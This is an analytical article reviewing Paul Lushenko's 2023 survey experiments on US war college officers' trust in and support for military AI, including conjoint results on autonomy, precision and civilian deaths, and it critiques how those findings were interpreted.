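# Paul Lushenko's survey experiments on US military officers' trust in AI

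## Who was surveyed, and how trust in AI was measured

Paul Lushenko is a US Army lieutenant colonel and political scientist who studies what soldiers and civilians think of drones and artificial intelligence (AI) in war. In October 2023, while teaching at the US Army War College, he ran survey experiments on officers there and at the US Naval War College to find out what makes them trust military AI. In a survey experiment, the researcher randomly assigns respondents different descriptions, so that differences in their answers can be traced to what they read. One experiment compared four ways of using AI in war. The other varied nine features of an AI-enabled technology at once, and its full results appeared in January 2026.

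Both stem from a practical worry. American military plans rely on human-machine teaming, in which people and AI systems work together on a military task. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) doubts the plans' usual assumption that people will be willing to work this way. Officers may override a system they distrust so often that it brings no benefit, or trust it so much that they act on its mistakes.

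### The officers

Lushenko is himself a US military officer. George Washington University's profile *Dr. Paul Lushenko* lists ten combat deployments, a doctorate in international relations from Cornell, a master's degree from the Naval War College, and books on drone warfare and how the public judges it. His last operational post before teaching was senior intelligence officer for the special operations task force in Afghanistan, according to The Conversation's *Paul Lushenko*. In July 2026, the page *Paul Lushenko* in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, listed him as chief strategist of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which works on defenses against drones, and as an adjunct professor at the college.

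The war colleges teach strategy to experienced officers. The Army's is in Carlisle, Pennsylvania, and the Navy's is in Newport, Rhode Island. Lushenko surveyed mainly field-grade officers, which in the Army means majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. Most respondents were between 36 and 55 years old. The services select these students, and their views matter mainly because future generals and admirals come from among them. Officers at that level have some say in which technologies the military develops and how units train with them, even when the order to adopt AI comes from above.

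The nine-feature experiment had a small sample of nearly one hundred usable responses, according to *Trust but verify*, a Modern War Institute commentary in which Lushenko gave early results. He calls it a convenience sample there, meaning that he surveyed people within reach, and says it does not represent the US military, the Army or the Navy. In the 2026 article he describes it as representative of senior officers at the two colleges, which holds only if the students who answered resemble the classmates who did not. Lushenko also thinks that older officers in a cautious institution may lean toward distrusting AI from the start.

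### Autonomy, trust and support

Military AI systems differ in how much control people keep. With a human "on the loop," a person supervises the algorithm's recommendations and can step in. With a human "off the loop," the system operates without that oversight. The surveys use three levels of human control: manual operation, mixed initiative (the AI shares control with a human) and full autonomy (the AI operates without human control).

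Military AI also differs in its purpose. A weapon with AI on board may find and strike a target, while decision-support software sifts intelligence or suggests courses of action to a commander, who then decides. A mistake in the software does harm only if somebody acts on it, but if the decision is whether to escalate a crisis, the harm can be far greater than that of one misdirected missile.

Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will reliably perform as expected. In practice his respondents decided nothing. They read a description and gave a number from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust), so what he has is a stated belief about performance. Three neighboring ideas need keeping apart from it:

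- Support is approval of adopting or using the technology. An officer may doubt that a drone will work well and still want it, because the enemy has one.
- Trustworthiness belongs to the system. Engineers establish it by testing, and no opinion survey can.
- Reliance is what a person does with a machine's output when there is something at stake. Lushenko himself warns that trust in AI may amount to over-reliance.

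His definition is also narrower than some others. *Beyond the machine*, a 2026 article on public trust in AI, draws on a tradition that counts beliefs about a system's benevolence and integrity as well as its competence. Lushenko deliberately leaves out legitimacy and rightful conduct, but his respondents may not have, since a single rating cannot show whether an officer was considering them. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, go further and argue that trust in AI "is not one thing", because it varies with the system, the person and the context.

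### The quarrel over drones

The best-known earlier study of whether American troops trust a new military technology dealt with drones, and it shows how much these definitions matter. In 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked about 450 joint terminal attack controllers and joint fires observers, who direct or help direct air strikes from the ground, whether they would want a crewed aircraft or a drone in various hypothetical situations. They preferred crewed aircraft, most strongly when the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high. Almost 90 percent preferred crewed aircraft in those scenarios.

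In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete the mission, from trust, the willingness to use one. Lushenko uses "trust" to mean something close to their "confidence," and what he calls "support" is closer to their "trust." Macdonald and Schneider also tested whether familiarity with drones made a difference. On average, only 20 percent of the strikes their respondents had controlled involved drones. Respondents with more drone experience liked drones slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .308).

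Askonas and Howard (2018) quickly disputed the finding in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, arguing that controllers choose aircraft by capability and crew skill, and that warm feelings toward a pilot overhead have little to do with the choice. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018) responded more mildly. It agreed that troops had such concerns but said better drones could address many of them, for instance by widening the pilot's narrow camera view of the ground.

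The most detailed rebuttal was *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* by Anderson, Blair and colleagues (2018), a group of nine that included several drone pilots. They used combat records to challenge the survey. In Sirte, Libya, over 70 percent of strikes by Reaper drones were "danger close," near enough to friendly troops to put them at serious risk, and some landed within 25 meters of them. The ground commander has to approve such a strike explicitly. Anderson, Blair and colleagues also objected that the sample included fires observers, who are not qualified to control air strikes, and that Macdonald and Schneider had let respondents suggest further respondents, which tends to recruit friends who agree with each other.

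Macdonald and Schneider had already conceded that their data were a snapshot of such a sample. The combat records do not settle the matter either. They show which aircraft controllers used, but a soldier under fire may use whatever is overhead while wishing for something else. Anderson and colleagues reply that drone strikes kept increasing even as more crewed fighters arrived. This is reasonable, but it is still evidence of reliance rather than belief. They also make a point that matters more for AI, which is that a human crew flies the Reaper remotely, so a controller who talks to that crew is teaming with people. The dispute leaves open how troops would regard a machine that makes its own choices.

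### How the experiments work

Lushenko's experiments use random assignment to test whether the description of an AI system affects officers' trust in it. If chance alone decides who reads about an autonomous drone and who reads about a supervised one, the two groups will on average be alike in age, branch, temperament and everything else. If their ratings then differ by more than chance would explain, the description caused the difference. Simply asking officers how far they trust the AI systems they have worked with would not isolate the cause, because those with experience of a good system might also be younger or come from a more technical branch. The experimental results apply to the people in the sample, and extending them to other officers requires a further argument that those officers would respond in the same way.

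In the simplest survey experiment, each person reads one scenario, and the researcher compares groups that read different scenarios. The results are easy to interpret, but the design can require many respondents. Nine features with only two versions each make 512 combinations, more than five times the number of officers Lushenko had. A conjoint experiment needs fewer people because each respondent reads several descriptions in which all the features vary at random, and the researcher estimates the effect of each feature across all the descriptions.

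An invented example shows the arithmetic. Respondents rate their trust in a scouting drone from 1 to 5. The drone is correct either 85 or 99 percent of the time, and it is under either shared control or full autonomy. The average ratings come out like this:

| | Shared control | Full autonomy | Marginal mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 percent correct | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 99 percent correct | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
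| Marginal mean | 3.5 | 3.0 | |

A marginal mean is the average rating of all descriptions with a given level of a feature. For 99 percent accuracy, it is the average of 4.0 and 3.2, or 3.6. The average marginal component effect (AMCE) is the average change in the rating when one feature switches from its baseline level to another. With 85 percent as the baseline, the AMCE of 99 percent accuracy is 3.6 minus 2.9, or 0.7. With shared control as the baseline, full autonomy has an AMCE of −0.5.

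Here the extra accuracy adds 1 point under shared control but only 0.4 under full autonomy, and the AMCE of 0.7 is the average of the two. Because an average doesn't show such differences, researchers also test for interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on another.

Lushenko converts the five-point scale to one running from 0 to 1, so a difference of 0.10 in his results equals 0.4 of a point on the original scale. He describes the AMCE as a change in the probability of trust, but it is better read as a change in the average rating, because officers gave ratings rather than yes-or-no answers.

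Each officer rated nine descriptions, so Lushenko collected over eight hundred ratings from a small number of officers. Nine ratings from one officer provide less information than one rating from each of nine officers, because a habitually skeptical officer rates everything low. Lushenko adjusted his margins of error to account for this.

### The 2023 public study and the trust paradox

Before Lushenko surveyed officers, he helped Sarah Kreps, Julie George and Adi Rao run a conjoint experiment on the American public. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence “Trust paradox”*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) proposed that people support the use of AI technologies more than they trust them. In October 2022, the team surveyed 1,008 Americans through an online panel, with quotas to match the population by age, gender, race and location.

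In the first part of the study, respondents rated descriptions of AI that differed in four features, with 135 possible combinations. The AI was used in cars, armed drones, surgery, police surveillance or social media moderation; it ran manually, by mixed initiative or with full autonomy; it was correct 85, 90 or 99 percent of the time; and it was regulated by government agencies, private industry or its own users. Respondents rated their support and trust separately from 1 to 5. The analysis uses 5,040 ratings of each, five per person.

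Support came out ahead of trust in every domain. On the 0-to-1 scale the gap was widest for police surveillance, at 0.059, and narrowest for social media moderation, at 0.045, with armed drones at 0.054. The AMCEs, this time on the original five-point scale and adjusted for respondents' age, politics and other traits, show what moved the two ratings:

| Change in the description | Support | Trust |
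|---|---|---|
| From 85 to 99 percent correct | +0.39 | +0.37 |
| From 85 to 90 percent correct | +0.11 | +0.07* |
| From manual to full autonomy | −0.13 | −0.12 |
| From manual to mixed initiative | +0.02* | +0.03* |
| From cars to police surveillance | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| From regulation by users to regulation by government | +0.04* | 0.00* |

*Not distinguishable from zero at the usual 5 percent level.

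Accuracy affected ratings most, and respondents rated AI lower when it operated without a human. Who regulated the AI made no detectable difference. All four features together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in ratings, so most of the variation came from differences among respondents rather than among the AI systems they rated.

Kreps and colleagues found that support exceeded trust by a small and very consistent margin, about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, which hardly changed with the degree of autonomy. "Paradox" is a strong word for a gap of that size. The average respondent did not distrust the technology, so the results fall well short of showing that people support machines they actively distrust. For the baseline description, a manually operated car application that was correct 85 percent of the time and regulated by its users, the estimated trust rating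 was 3.10, just above the midpoint, compared with 3.27 for support.

The second part of the study examined why people might support AI without trusting it. Each respondent read a single scenario, about drones, cars or social media moderation, in which AI either enhanced human judgment or replaced it; a control group read one general sentence about progress in AI. The researchers then asked about five possible explanations: fear of missing out, a judgment that benefits outweigh risks, the efficiency of AI compared with people, optimism about future safeguards, and transparency. All but transparency helped explain how the scenarios changed people's attitudes. This evidence is weaker than that of the first part because the researchers assigned the scenarios at random but could not assign the beliefs, and they say the second experiment does not test the paradox directly.

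Lushenko reused the study's levels of accuracy and autonomy in his nine-feature experiment and added features closer to an officer's work, such as civilian deaths and mission success. He is the sole author of the reports on the officers. His co-author for the cadet surveys was the philosopher Robert Sparrow, with whom he wrote *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024).

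## Four ways of using AI in war: what officers trusted and what they supported

The simpler of Lushenko's two October 2023 experiments varied only the level of decision the AI worked on and whether a human or a machine had oversight. The decisions were either tactical, about how to fight on the battlefield, or strategic, about how to win the war. Officers were randomly assigned to one of the four combinations or to a baseline group, whose scenario specified neither the level nor the oversight. They all then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from 1 to 5.

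The main account of the results is Lushenko's (2023) essay *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, dated November 29, 2023. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), a magazine best known for its coverage of nuclear risk, published it as *AI and the future of warfare*. Lushenko's 2026 journal article on the nine-feature experiment cites no journal article on the experiment about four ways of using AI.

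### Centaurs, minotaurs and the AI general

Lushenko named each combination. The examples below illustrate the four types but are not the wording officers read, which the essay does not print.

| | Human oversight | Machine oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical decisions | Centaur warfare: a drone flies itself, but a person decides what it strikes | Minotaur warfare: software picks targets and assigns them to gun crews, who load and fire |
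| Strategic decisions | Mosaic warfare: software forecasts the enemy's moves and suggests a strategy, and commanders decide | Singleton warfare: an "AI general" directs the war |

The term "centaur warfighting" comes from the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who argued that people and machines fight better together than either does alone. The centaur's human head on a horse's body represents a person in charge of a machine. One of Scharre's examples is a radar-guided Gatling gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The gun can find and destroy targets by itself, but American doctrine requires a person to authorize each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

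Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, replied that machines will more often direct people. Their image is the minotaur, which has a bull's head on a man's body. They argue that because AI has advanced faster than robotics, it is more practical for machines to do the thinking and people the physical work. Software can already combine data from many sensors and rank targets, while robots still struggle with mud, snow and handling ammunition. In a podcast carried by the US Air Force, Sparrow said that ChatGPT could probably write passable orders to deploy troops, but a robot could not empty a wastepaper basket. Scharre called the paper "great" in reply.

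Sparrow and Henschke say Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Workers follow an algorithm's directions on what to fetch and from which shelf, and they could not find the goods without it because the storage follows no fixed layout. The military version might start with a soldier's headset that only suggests targets. If its suggestions are usually right, ignoring them endangers the squad, so they gradually become orders in practice. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that even Scharre's Gatling gun is a minotaur, because its operator is unlikely to overrule it. If so, officers who read a scenario with "human oversight" learn who has formal authority over the AI, but not who would really decide.

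The term "singleton" was also in military use before the experiment. Zweibelson's *The Singleton Paradox* (2023) applied it to a future artificial intelligence that might disrupt war itself.

Lushenko's idea of minotaur warfare is less clear than Sparrow and Henschke's. Like them, he describes it as machine control of humans in combat, but he introduces machine oversight with "killer robots" that choose targets with no human involved. An officer might welcome an autonomous drone but refuse to take orders from a computer. Without the scenarios, it is hard to know which of these the officers had in mind when they rated minotaur warfare.

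### Ratings against the baseline

Lushenko reports that officers generally distrusted AI weapons and trusted singleton warfare least. Their trust in it was 18.8 percent lower than in the baseline group, and their support was 18.3 percent lower. Trust in mosaic warfare was 10.5 percent lower, and support for minotaur warfare changed by about 6.5 percent. The essay uses a chart, rather than numbers in the text, to show the changes in trust in centaur and minotaur warfare and in support for centaur and mosaic warfare.

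Lushenko reports a 6.5 percent change in support for minotaur warfare without saying whether support rose or fell. He introduces the figure with "however," right after reporting a fall for singleton warfare, which suggests a rise. But he claims only that officers supported minotaur warfare more than the other three types, which would also be true if support for it fell by 6.5 percent and support for the others fell further. A rise would mean that officers preferred minotaur warfare to an unspecified military AI, while a fall would mean that they preferred it only to the other three types.

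Mosaic and singleton warfare make the most useful comparison because both involve strategic decisions and differ only in who has oversight. Trust fell 8.3 percentage points further for singleton warfare, where the machine has oversight. Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control. This is plausible, but he reports only tests of each type against the baseline, not against each other. The fall for mosaic warfare is also uncertain. It was statistically significant when he compared group averages, but not when he estimated the average marginal effect, a second measure of how much the scenario changed trust. The fall for singleton warfare was significant on both measures.

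The baseline makes all these percentages harder to interpret. Officers in the baseline group had to imagine the system, and one who pictured software for sorting intelligence would probably rate it higher than one who pictured a killer robot. If most of them thought of familiar tools under human supervision, nearly any scenario in which AI helps to make strategy would look worse by comparison, and the 10.5 percent fall would reveal little about human oversight.

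Lushenko doesn't say how many officers took part or how many were in each group. They were again a convenience sample. If they numbered nearly a hundred, as in the nine-feature experiment, each group had about 20. If the baseline group's average trust was 3 and individual ratings typically varied by about a point, the reported falls would take average trust to about 2.4 for singleton warfare and 2.7 for mosaic warfare. The margin of error on a difference between two groups of 20 would be roughly 0.6 of a point, so a change of 6.5 percent, or 0.2 of a point, would be far too small to distinguish from chance. The groups may have been larger, or the officers' answers closer together, since Lushenko reports the singleton result as statistically significant. Even so, the small change in support for minotaur warfare is weak evidence of a real effect.

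### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

Lushenko's central finding is that officers, on average, supported minotaur warfare more than they trusted it, by a statistically significant margin. He considers this the same trust paradox seen among the American public. But the public's gap between support and trust was similar for every use of AI, while the officers' gap was mostly confined to minotaur warfare. For singleton warfare, their trust and support fell almost equally.

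The same officers rated both their trust and their support, so random assignment did not create the gap between the two. Comparing the randomly assigned groups can show whether the gap was wider in one group than in another. The essay describes such a difference but does not report a test of it.

Officers can support a targeting system without trusting it, since they may want an unreliable system if the alternative is worse. This gap between support and trust becomes a problem if the military buys a system because officers approve of it and they then refuse to rely on it.

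Lushenko attributes the gap partly to military culture. In the essay, he suggests that officers may feel obliged to embrace forms of warfare that go against their own preferences. He put it more strongly in a May 2024 Army War College podcast with Sparrow and Henschke, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, saying that senior officers "have been enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" because military leaders describe AI as a game changer that will keep American forces deadlier than their adversaries.

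The experiment did not test this, since none of the scenarios varied what an officer's superiors thought of the system. The indirect evidence is mixed. If officers felt a general pressure to be enthusiastic about AI, their support for singleton warfare should have held up too, but it fell as far as their trust did. The pressure might instead apply only to the kinds of warfare that the services promote. Lushenko says that minotaur warfare is the basis of emerging Army and Navy concepts. However, Sparrow and Henschke read Pentagon, Army and Navy planning documents from 2010 to 2021 and found that the documents described centaur warfare, with people in charge. If officers were repeating the views in those documents, they should have supported centaur warfare most.

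In the podcast, Lushenko also mentions a survey experiment on Army chaplains' views of drone strikes, in which chaplains could regard a strike as legitimate but support it less. Legitimacy differs from trust, and chaplains are an unusual group, but the result suggests that military culture does not automatically raise support above every other judgment. A direct test would tell some officers that senior leaders favor a system, tell others that the leaders doubt it, and check whether support changes while trust does not.

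Another explanation is that officers accept a risky tool because it is fast and an adversary may have it. The essay suggests that speed matters because officers expect AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and hitting it, which senior leaders consider vital against a strong opponent. Sparrow and Henschke expect minotaur teams to defeat centaur teams, so an army that refuses to use minotaur teams may lose to one that does. This would account for high support at the tactical level, where seconds matter, and low support for an AI that runs the whole war. Lushenko quotes the security scholar Kenneth Payne, who similarly writes that "warbots will make incredible combatants, but limited strategists."

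Fear of a rival could lead officers to support AI without trusting it, but the evidence for this is thin. Officers who thought that other countries' adoption of AI compels the United States to follow did tend to trust AI more, but this correlation doesn't explain why support would rise without trust. In the nine-feature experiment, Lushenko found that the identity of other countries using the technology made no detectable difference to trust, and he did not ask about support. Expected speed and fear of a rival still explain the gap between support and trust more simply than enculturation does, because they fit both the support for minotaur warfare and the rejection of singleton warfare.

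A third account appeared in 2026 in *Military and Public Attitudes for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, the Australian National University's flyer for a talk Lushenko was to give there on June 2. It restates the paradox for "individuals" in general and attributes their support to the benefits they perceive and their expectation that humans will oversee the AI. That expectation does not easily explain the officers' responses, because their gap appeared mainly where a machine had oversight. It could still apply if they assumed that a human commander stood above the machine. Sparrow and Henschke make a similar assumption when they write that one would hope to see human officers commanding any AI squad leader.

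Asking officers what they meant might settle some of this. Jerilyn Packer, an educator at the Army War College, was using interviews and focus groups to find out what shapes senior officers' trust in military AI when she and Lushenko gave an interview to Visualising War, a University of St Andrews podcast.

### Beliefs, education and training

Lushenko also asked officers about their beliefs and backgrounds and compared their answers with their ratings, controlling for the scenario each had read. Officers who believed that the United States has a moral obligation to use military AI abroad trusted and supported it more. Those who thought military force was necessary to maintain global order also supported military AI more. Officers with more education trusted it less.

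The experiment did not randomly assign these beliefs or degrees, so they may not have caused the ratings. Officers who already trust AI may therefore come to believe that the country ought to use it. Lushenko suggests that greater or more specialized knowledge leads officers to question the merits of AI, but the result concerns general education, and an advanced degree in history teaches little about machine learning. Education may also be related to age, branch or type of job.

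His advice is nevertheless mostly about education. He describes three ways military schools teach AI, each with a drawback. Some include a single lesson in a broader course, which reaches everyone but is shallow. Others offer electives, which go deeper but attract only a few volunteers. The Army War College teaches data and AI throughout its main courses, which takes time from other subjects and depends on the faculty having the expertise.

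Lushenko wants the Joint Staff directorate responsible for training and education to plan a sequence of instruction across an officer's career. Cadets would learn the basic concepts. Junior and mid-grade officers would apply them in training, on deployment and at staff college, and war college students would study the moral and strategic questions. He concedes that this would take time and money and that rivalries between the services could hinder it. The experiment offers little support for the plan because no group of officers received training, though the plan may well be sensible.

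Henschke argues in Lushenko and colleagues' podcast that people tend to hear "trust" as praise, though it is easy to trust the wrong thing. He treats trust as an unquestioning attitude, which is dangerous when the machine's advice matters. He wants military culture to encourage questions about AI, much as training in the laws of war taught soldiers when to question an order. By this standard, the officers may be right to have little trust in singleton warfare. Lushenko recommends that the military test AI more and align its use with servicemembers' expectations. Testing would help officers learn what a system can do, but aligning its use with their expectations helps only if those expectations are sound.

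Sparrow adds in the podcast that telling soldiers to check a machine's information achieves nothing if they have lost the skills to do so, so they also have to practice without the machine. Lushenko describes a war college exercise on this problem. One group of students planned without AI, another used it to check for things they had missed, and a third used it from the start to write a policy. The students' feedback convinced him that officers need enough experience to recognize when the AI is wrong. This is his impression from teaching the class, and he gives no measure of which group planned best.

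### From minotaurs to nuclear weapons

In the essay, Lushenko cites wargames at the Naval War College and elsewhere in which cyber capabilities encouraged both automation and pre-delegation, which means giving lower-level commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons. He then asks whether officers who support minotaur warfare would also support handing nuclear decisions to a tactical-level AI that they do not trust.

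He admits that the idea may seem outlandish, given the strong taboo on using nuclear weapons and the president's sole authority to order their use. He raises it because Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine led the American military to reconsider limited nuclear war, and the war colleges renewed their teaching on how to operate during one.

The experiment varied decision level and oversight, and nothing in Lushenko's account suggests that any scenario mentioned nuclear weapons. In extrapolating from the results, he treats a nuclear strike by a battlefield unit as a tactical decision. Officers might well see it as strategic, because a single use could transform the war, and both trust and support fell by more than 18 percent when machines oversaw strategic decisions. If officers do see it that way, the results suggest they would reject the idea. Lushenko says the question needs far more testing,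 and his Modern War Institute commentary on the nine-feature experiment again lists nuclear weapons among the subjects for further study.

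## Nine features of a military AI system and their effect on trust

Officers who read about minotaur or singleton warfare learned who oversaw the AI and what kind of decision it worked on, but not how often it made mistakes or how many people it killed. In his second October 2023 experiment, Lushenko supplied such details and varied them at random. He preregistered the study, recording his plan in advance. Nearly one hundred officers each rated their trust in nine scenarios.

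### The scenarios

Every scenario began with the United States in a large war against a "peer adversary" and the Army adopting "a new AI-enabled military technology." The officer then read about the circumstances and outcomes, covering nine features.

| Feature | Levels, baseline first | Where Lushenko expected most trust |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Aerial, ground, space | Ground |
| Purpose | Strikes, then non-lethal tasks such as intelligence collection, communication relay and protection | Non-lethal tasks |
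| Precision | Moderate, substantial, maximum | Maximum |
| Autonomy | Mixed initiative, manual, full | Anything short of full |
| Civilian deaths | 0–2, then higher ranges such as 20–22 and 200–220 | Fewest deaths |
| Soldiers saved | 0–2, then higher ranges such as 20–22 and 200–220 | Most saved |
| Contribution to the mission | Medium, low, high | High |
| Regulation | None, US, international | International |
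| Other country using it | Saudi Arabia, Israel, France, Turkey, China, Russia | Adversaries |

The precision levels come from the public study, where they meant 85, 90 and 99 percent correct. Civilian deaths could be very high, and one officer commented on a system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 people.

A scenario built from these levels might describe a drone that carries out strikes with full autonomy and substantial precision. It kills 20 to 22 civilians, saves 200 to 220 soldiers and contributes highly to the mission. US regulations govern it, and France has adopted it too. The officer rates it from 1 to 5. The next scenario might describe a ground-based communication relay, with every other feature drawn again. Officers could also explain their ratings in their own words.

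### Effects on trust

Multiplying an average on Lushenko's 0-to-1 scale by 4 and adding 1 converts it back to the officers' 1-to-5 scale. An AMCE only needs to be multiplied by 4.

| Level | Average, 0–1 | Average, 1–5 | AMCE, 0–1 | AMCE in points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection | .68 | 3.72 | +.07 | +0.28 |
| Protection | .66 | 3.64 | +.05* | +0.20* |
| Moderate precision | .59 | 3.36 | baseline | baseline |
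| Maximum precision | .70 | 3.80 | +.11 | +0.44 |
| Mixed initiative | .68 | 3.72 | baseline | baseline |
| Full autonomy | .59 | 3.36 | −.09 | −0.36 |
| Most civilian deaths | .47 | 2.88 | −.31 | −1.24 |
| Fewest soldiers saved | .58 | 3.32 | baseline | baseline |
| High contribution to the mission | .67 | 3.68 | +.05 | +0.20 |
| International regulation | .67 | 3.68 | +.09 | +0.36 |

*Significant only at the 10 percent level.

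Lushenko counts results as statistically significant at the 10 percent level, which is more lenient than the usual 5 percent. He estimated more than twenty effects, so about two would pass by chance even if none of the features mattered. The evidence for the effects of precision, full autonomy and civilian deaths is much stronger, with p-values below .001.

Civilian deaths affected trust most. Officers' average rating was 1.24 points lower with the most deaths than with the fewest. The average with the most deaths was 2.88, which implies an average of about 4.1 with 0 to 2 deaths.

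It is less clear that this drop is a drop in trust as Lushenko defines it. His definition concerns whether a technology will perform as expected, but the scenarios told officers how it had performed. One officer wrote that they distrusted "fielding any system" that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save 0 to 2 soldiers, but would accept civilian casualties if the system saved at least as many US soldiers. That is a judgment about whether to use the system, which is closer to support than to trust. Lushenko did not ask officers to rate their support separately here, so he cannot tell the two apart.

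The effect of saving soldiers is harder to work out because Lushenko's account is muddled. He writes that trust was lowest with the most civilian deaths and the "lowest protection of soldiers," and reports an effect of +.04 for the second, which is not statistically significant. But saving 0 to 2 soldiers is the baseline, so it has no AMCE, and a positive effect would mean more trust. The .04 probably belongs to one of the higher levels.

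Scenarios with moderate, substantial and maximum precision appeared about equally often, and trust in them averaged .59, .62 and .70, so the overall average was about .64. If scenarios with the fewest soldiers saved averaged .58, the rest must have averaged about .66, or a third of a point higher on the officers' scale. Saving more soldiers therefore seems to have raised trust, but by far less than civilian deaths lowered it. Lushenko also concludes that civilian deaths affected trust more.

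Lushenko also infers that officers expect friendly casualties in war, and uses this to argue against Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who claim that remote warfare technologies erode moral constraints. However, the scenarios gave the number of soldiers saved, not the number lost. An officer who reads a civilian death toll in a survey also sees the moral harm clearly, while someone operating a weapon from far away may not. The results are better evidence against the other view he criticizes, that moral concerns matter little to the military's adoption of autonomous weapons.

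Precision and autonomy had effects of similar size. If the effects add together, officers would trust a fully autonomous system with maximum precision about as much as a shared-control system with moderate precision. Some officers would accept less human control in return for greater precision, including one who wanted accuracy above 95 percent for "strike systems without a human to hold accountable." Others would not, including one who would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

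Officers rated manual operation above full autonomy but below mixed initiative, so they did not simply want as much human control as possible. Moving from mixed initiative to full autonomy lowered trust by 0.36 of a point among officers, compared with about 0.15 among the public in the survey by Kreps and colleagues. Maximum precision raised trust by similar amounts in both groups, 0.44 for officers and 0.37 for the public. The public rated AI in cars and surgery as well as in drones, which may account for some of the difference over autonomy.

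Lushenko also tested whether autonomy mattered more when the AI carried out strikes, and reports an effect of −.12, or about half a point. He describes this as conditioning autonomy on purpose, which suggests that −.12 is the effect of full autonomy among strike scenarios alone. If so, it is only slightly larger than the −.09 across all purposes, and he overstates the result in the 2024 commentary when he says trust falls "sharply" for autonomous lethal operations. If −.12 is instead in addition to the separate effects of autonomy and strikes, the combination lowered officers' trust considerably more than either did alone.

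Trust fell once civilian deaths exceeded 20 to 22, no matter how much the AI contributed to the mission. Lushenko adds that officers typically trusted AI only if it contributed highly and saved more than 200 to 220 soldiers. This is hard to reconcile with his averages, because average trust was above the midpoint even in scenarios with the fewest soldiers saved.

The platform made no detectable difference to trust. Officers' ratings were about the same for systems on land, in the air and in space, though Lushenko had expected them to trust ground systems most because ground combat is vivid to them. It also did not matter which other country used the technology. He had expected competition with China and Russia to raise trust, and virtually all the officers identified those countries as adversaries. Some felt less confident when an adversary had the technology, and one pointed out that China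 might also have developed ways to counter it. Other officers may have felt more confident, and the two responses would then cancel out in the average.

### How skeptical were the officers?

In his Modern War Institute commentary, Lushenko concludes that service members question the merits of human-machine teaming. In the 2026 article, he says his results suggest they remain skeptical of AI. The officers' ratings are more favorable than these conclusions imply. The overall average of .64 is about 3.5 on the officers' scale, halfway between neutral and trusting. Only one of the averages he reports, the one for the most civilian deaths, is below the midpoint of 3, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.72 to 3.00. Even fully autonomous systems averaged 3.36. Lushenko himself says that trust was "still high" at the lower levels of precision.

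The averages conceal some distrust. If the effects add together, a fully autonomous strike system with moderate precision, no regulation and the most civilian deaths would score about 2.2. The overall average also depends on the mix of scenarios. Lushenko made very high death tolls as common as very low ones. A more realistic mix would probably include fewer very high death tolls and produce higher ratings.

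Lushenko's claim that officers' trust in AI is not automatic is better supported. Officers changed their ratings by more than a point in response to the AI's record, which they would not have done if they trusted it automatically. It is more accurate to call their trust conditional than to call them skeptical.

### Regulation and Congress

Officers trusted internationally regulated AI more than unregulated AI, by 0.36 of a point. Lushenko emphasizes this result, but officers trusted US-regulated AI almost as much. Their trust averaged .66, or 3.64 on the officers' scale, for US regulation and .67, or 3.68, for international regulation, a difference he reports is not statistically significant. One officer did say that international oversight was important to ensure compliance with international law. On average, though, officers appear to have wanted regulation without minding much who provided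 it. This is consistent with the public study, where every scenario had a regulator and the choice of regulator made no difference.

In the commentary, Lushenko describes the same result as trust in AI whose use "aligns with international law." But the scenarios varied who regulated the technology, not whether its use was lawful. An army can use a weapon lawfully or unlawfully whether or not the weapon is regulated.

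Officers who endorsed congressional approval for military AI also trusted it more, by .14 on the 0-to-1 scale, though the difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. Lushenko writes that congressional authorization "enhances" trust, but he did not vary it in the scenarios. He asked about such background views after the ratings, so officers who had just rated the technology highly may have been more willing to see Congress approve it. General confidence in government could also explain both answers. Lushenko suggests that approval might shield commanders from blame when something goes wrong, which is plausible but untested.

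### From the battlefield to the war room

In a commentary that the Modern War Institute published on January 16, 2024, and Brookings republished six days later, Lushenko presented these data in terms of trust in AI on the battlefield. He kept that framing for a talk that June at the Australian National University (ANU), which ANU announced under the title *Battlefield Trust for Human-Machine Teaming* (2024). When he spoke at the British International Studies Association in June 2025, the title referred to the war room and the subject had become strategic-level decision-making.

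The journal article of January 27, 2026 still treats the ratings as evidence about strategic trust. The commentary, which treats the same ratings as evidence about battlefield trust, reappeared that month in the Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026).

The change may reflect where the article was published, in a special issue of *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance* on the decision to go to war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) introduce the issue and explain that it deliberately shifts attention from weapons and targeting to AI that informs leaders' decisions on whether to start a war.

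In the prompt, the war is already under way, the Army has the technology, and the features include strikes and the type of platform. An officer reading it would more naturally picture a drone on a battlefield than software that advises a president. The prompt also does not mention a crisis, though Lushenko presents the results as the first experimental evidence on military trust in AI during crisis escalation.

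Lushenko defends the strategic reading on two grounds. First, the prompt describes large-scale combat, in which ground forces are decisive to the strategic outcome. Second, senior officers have to connect tactical operations to strategic aims, so they probably apply the same criteria to AI at every level of war. He cites work by Miron and colleagues on senior British officers in support, though its title suggests the study is about human augmentation. He invites scholars who disagree to rerun his survey with scenarios about deterrence or how to end a war.

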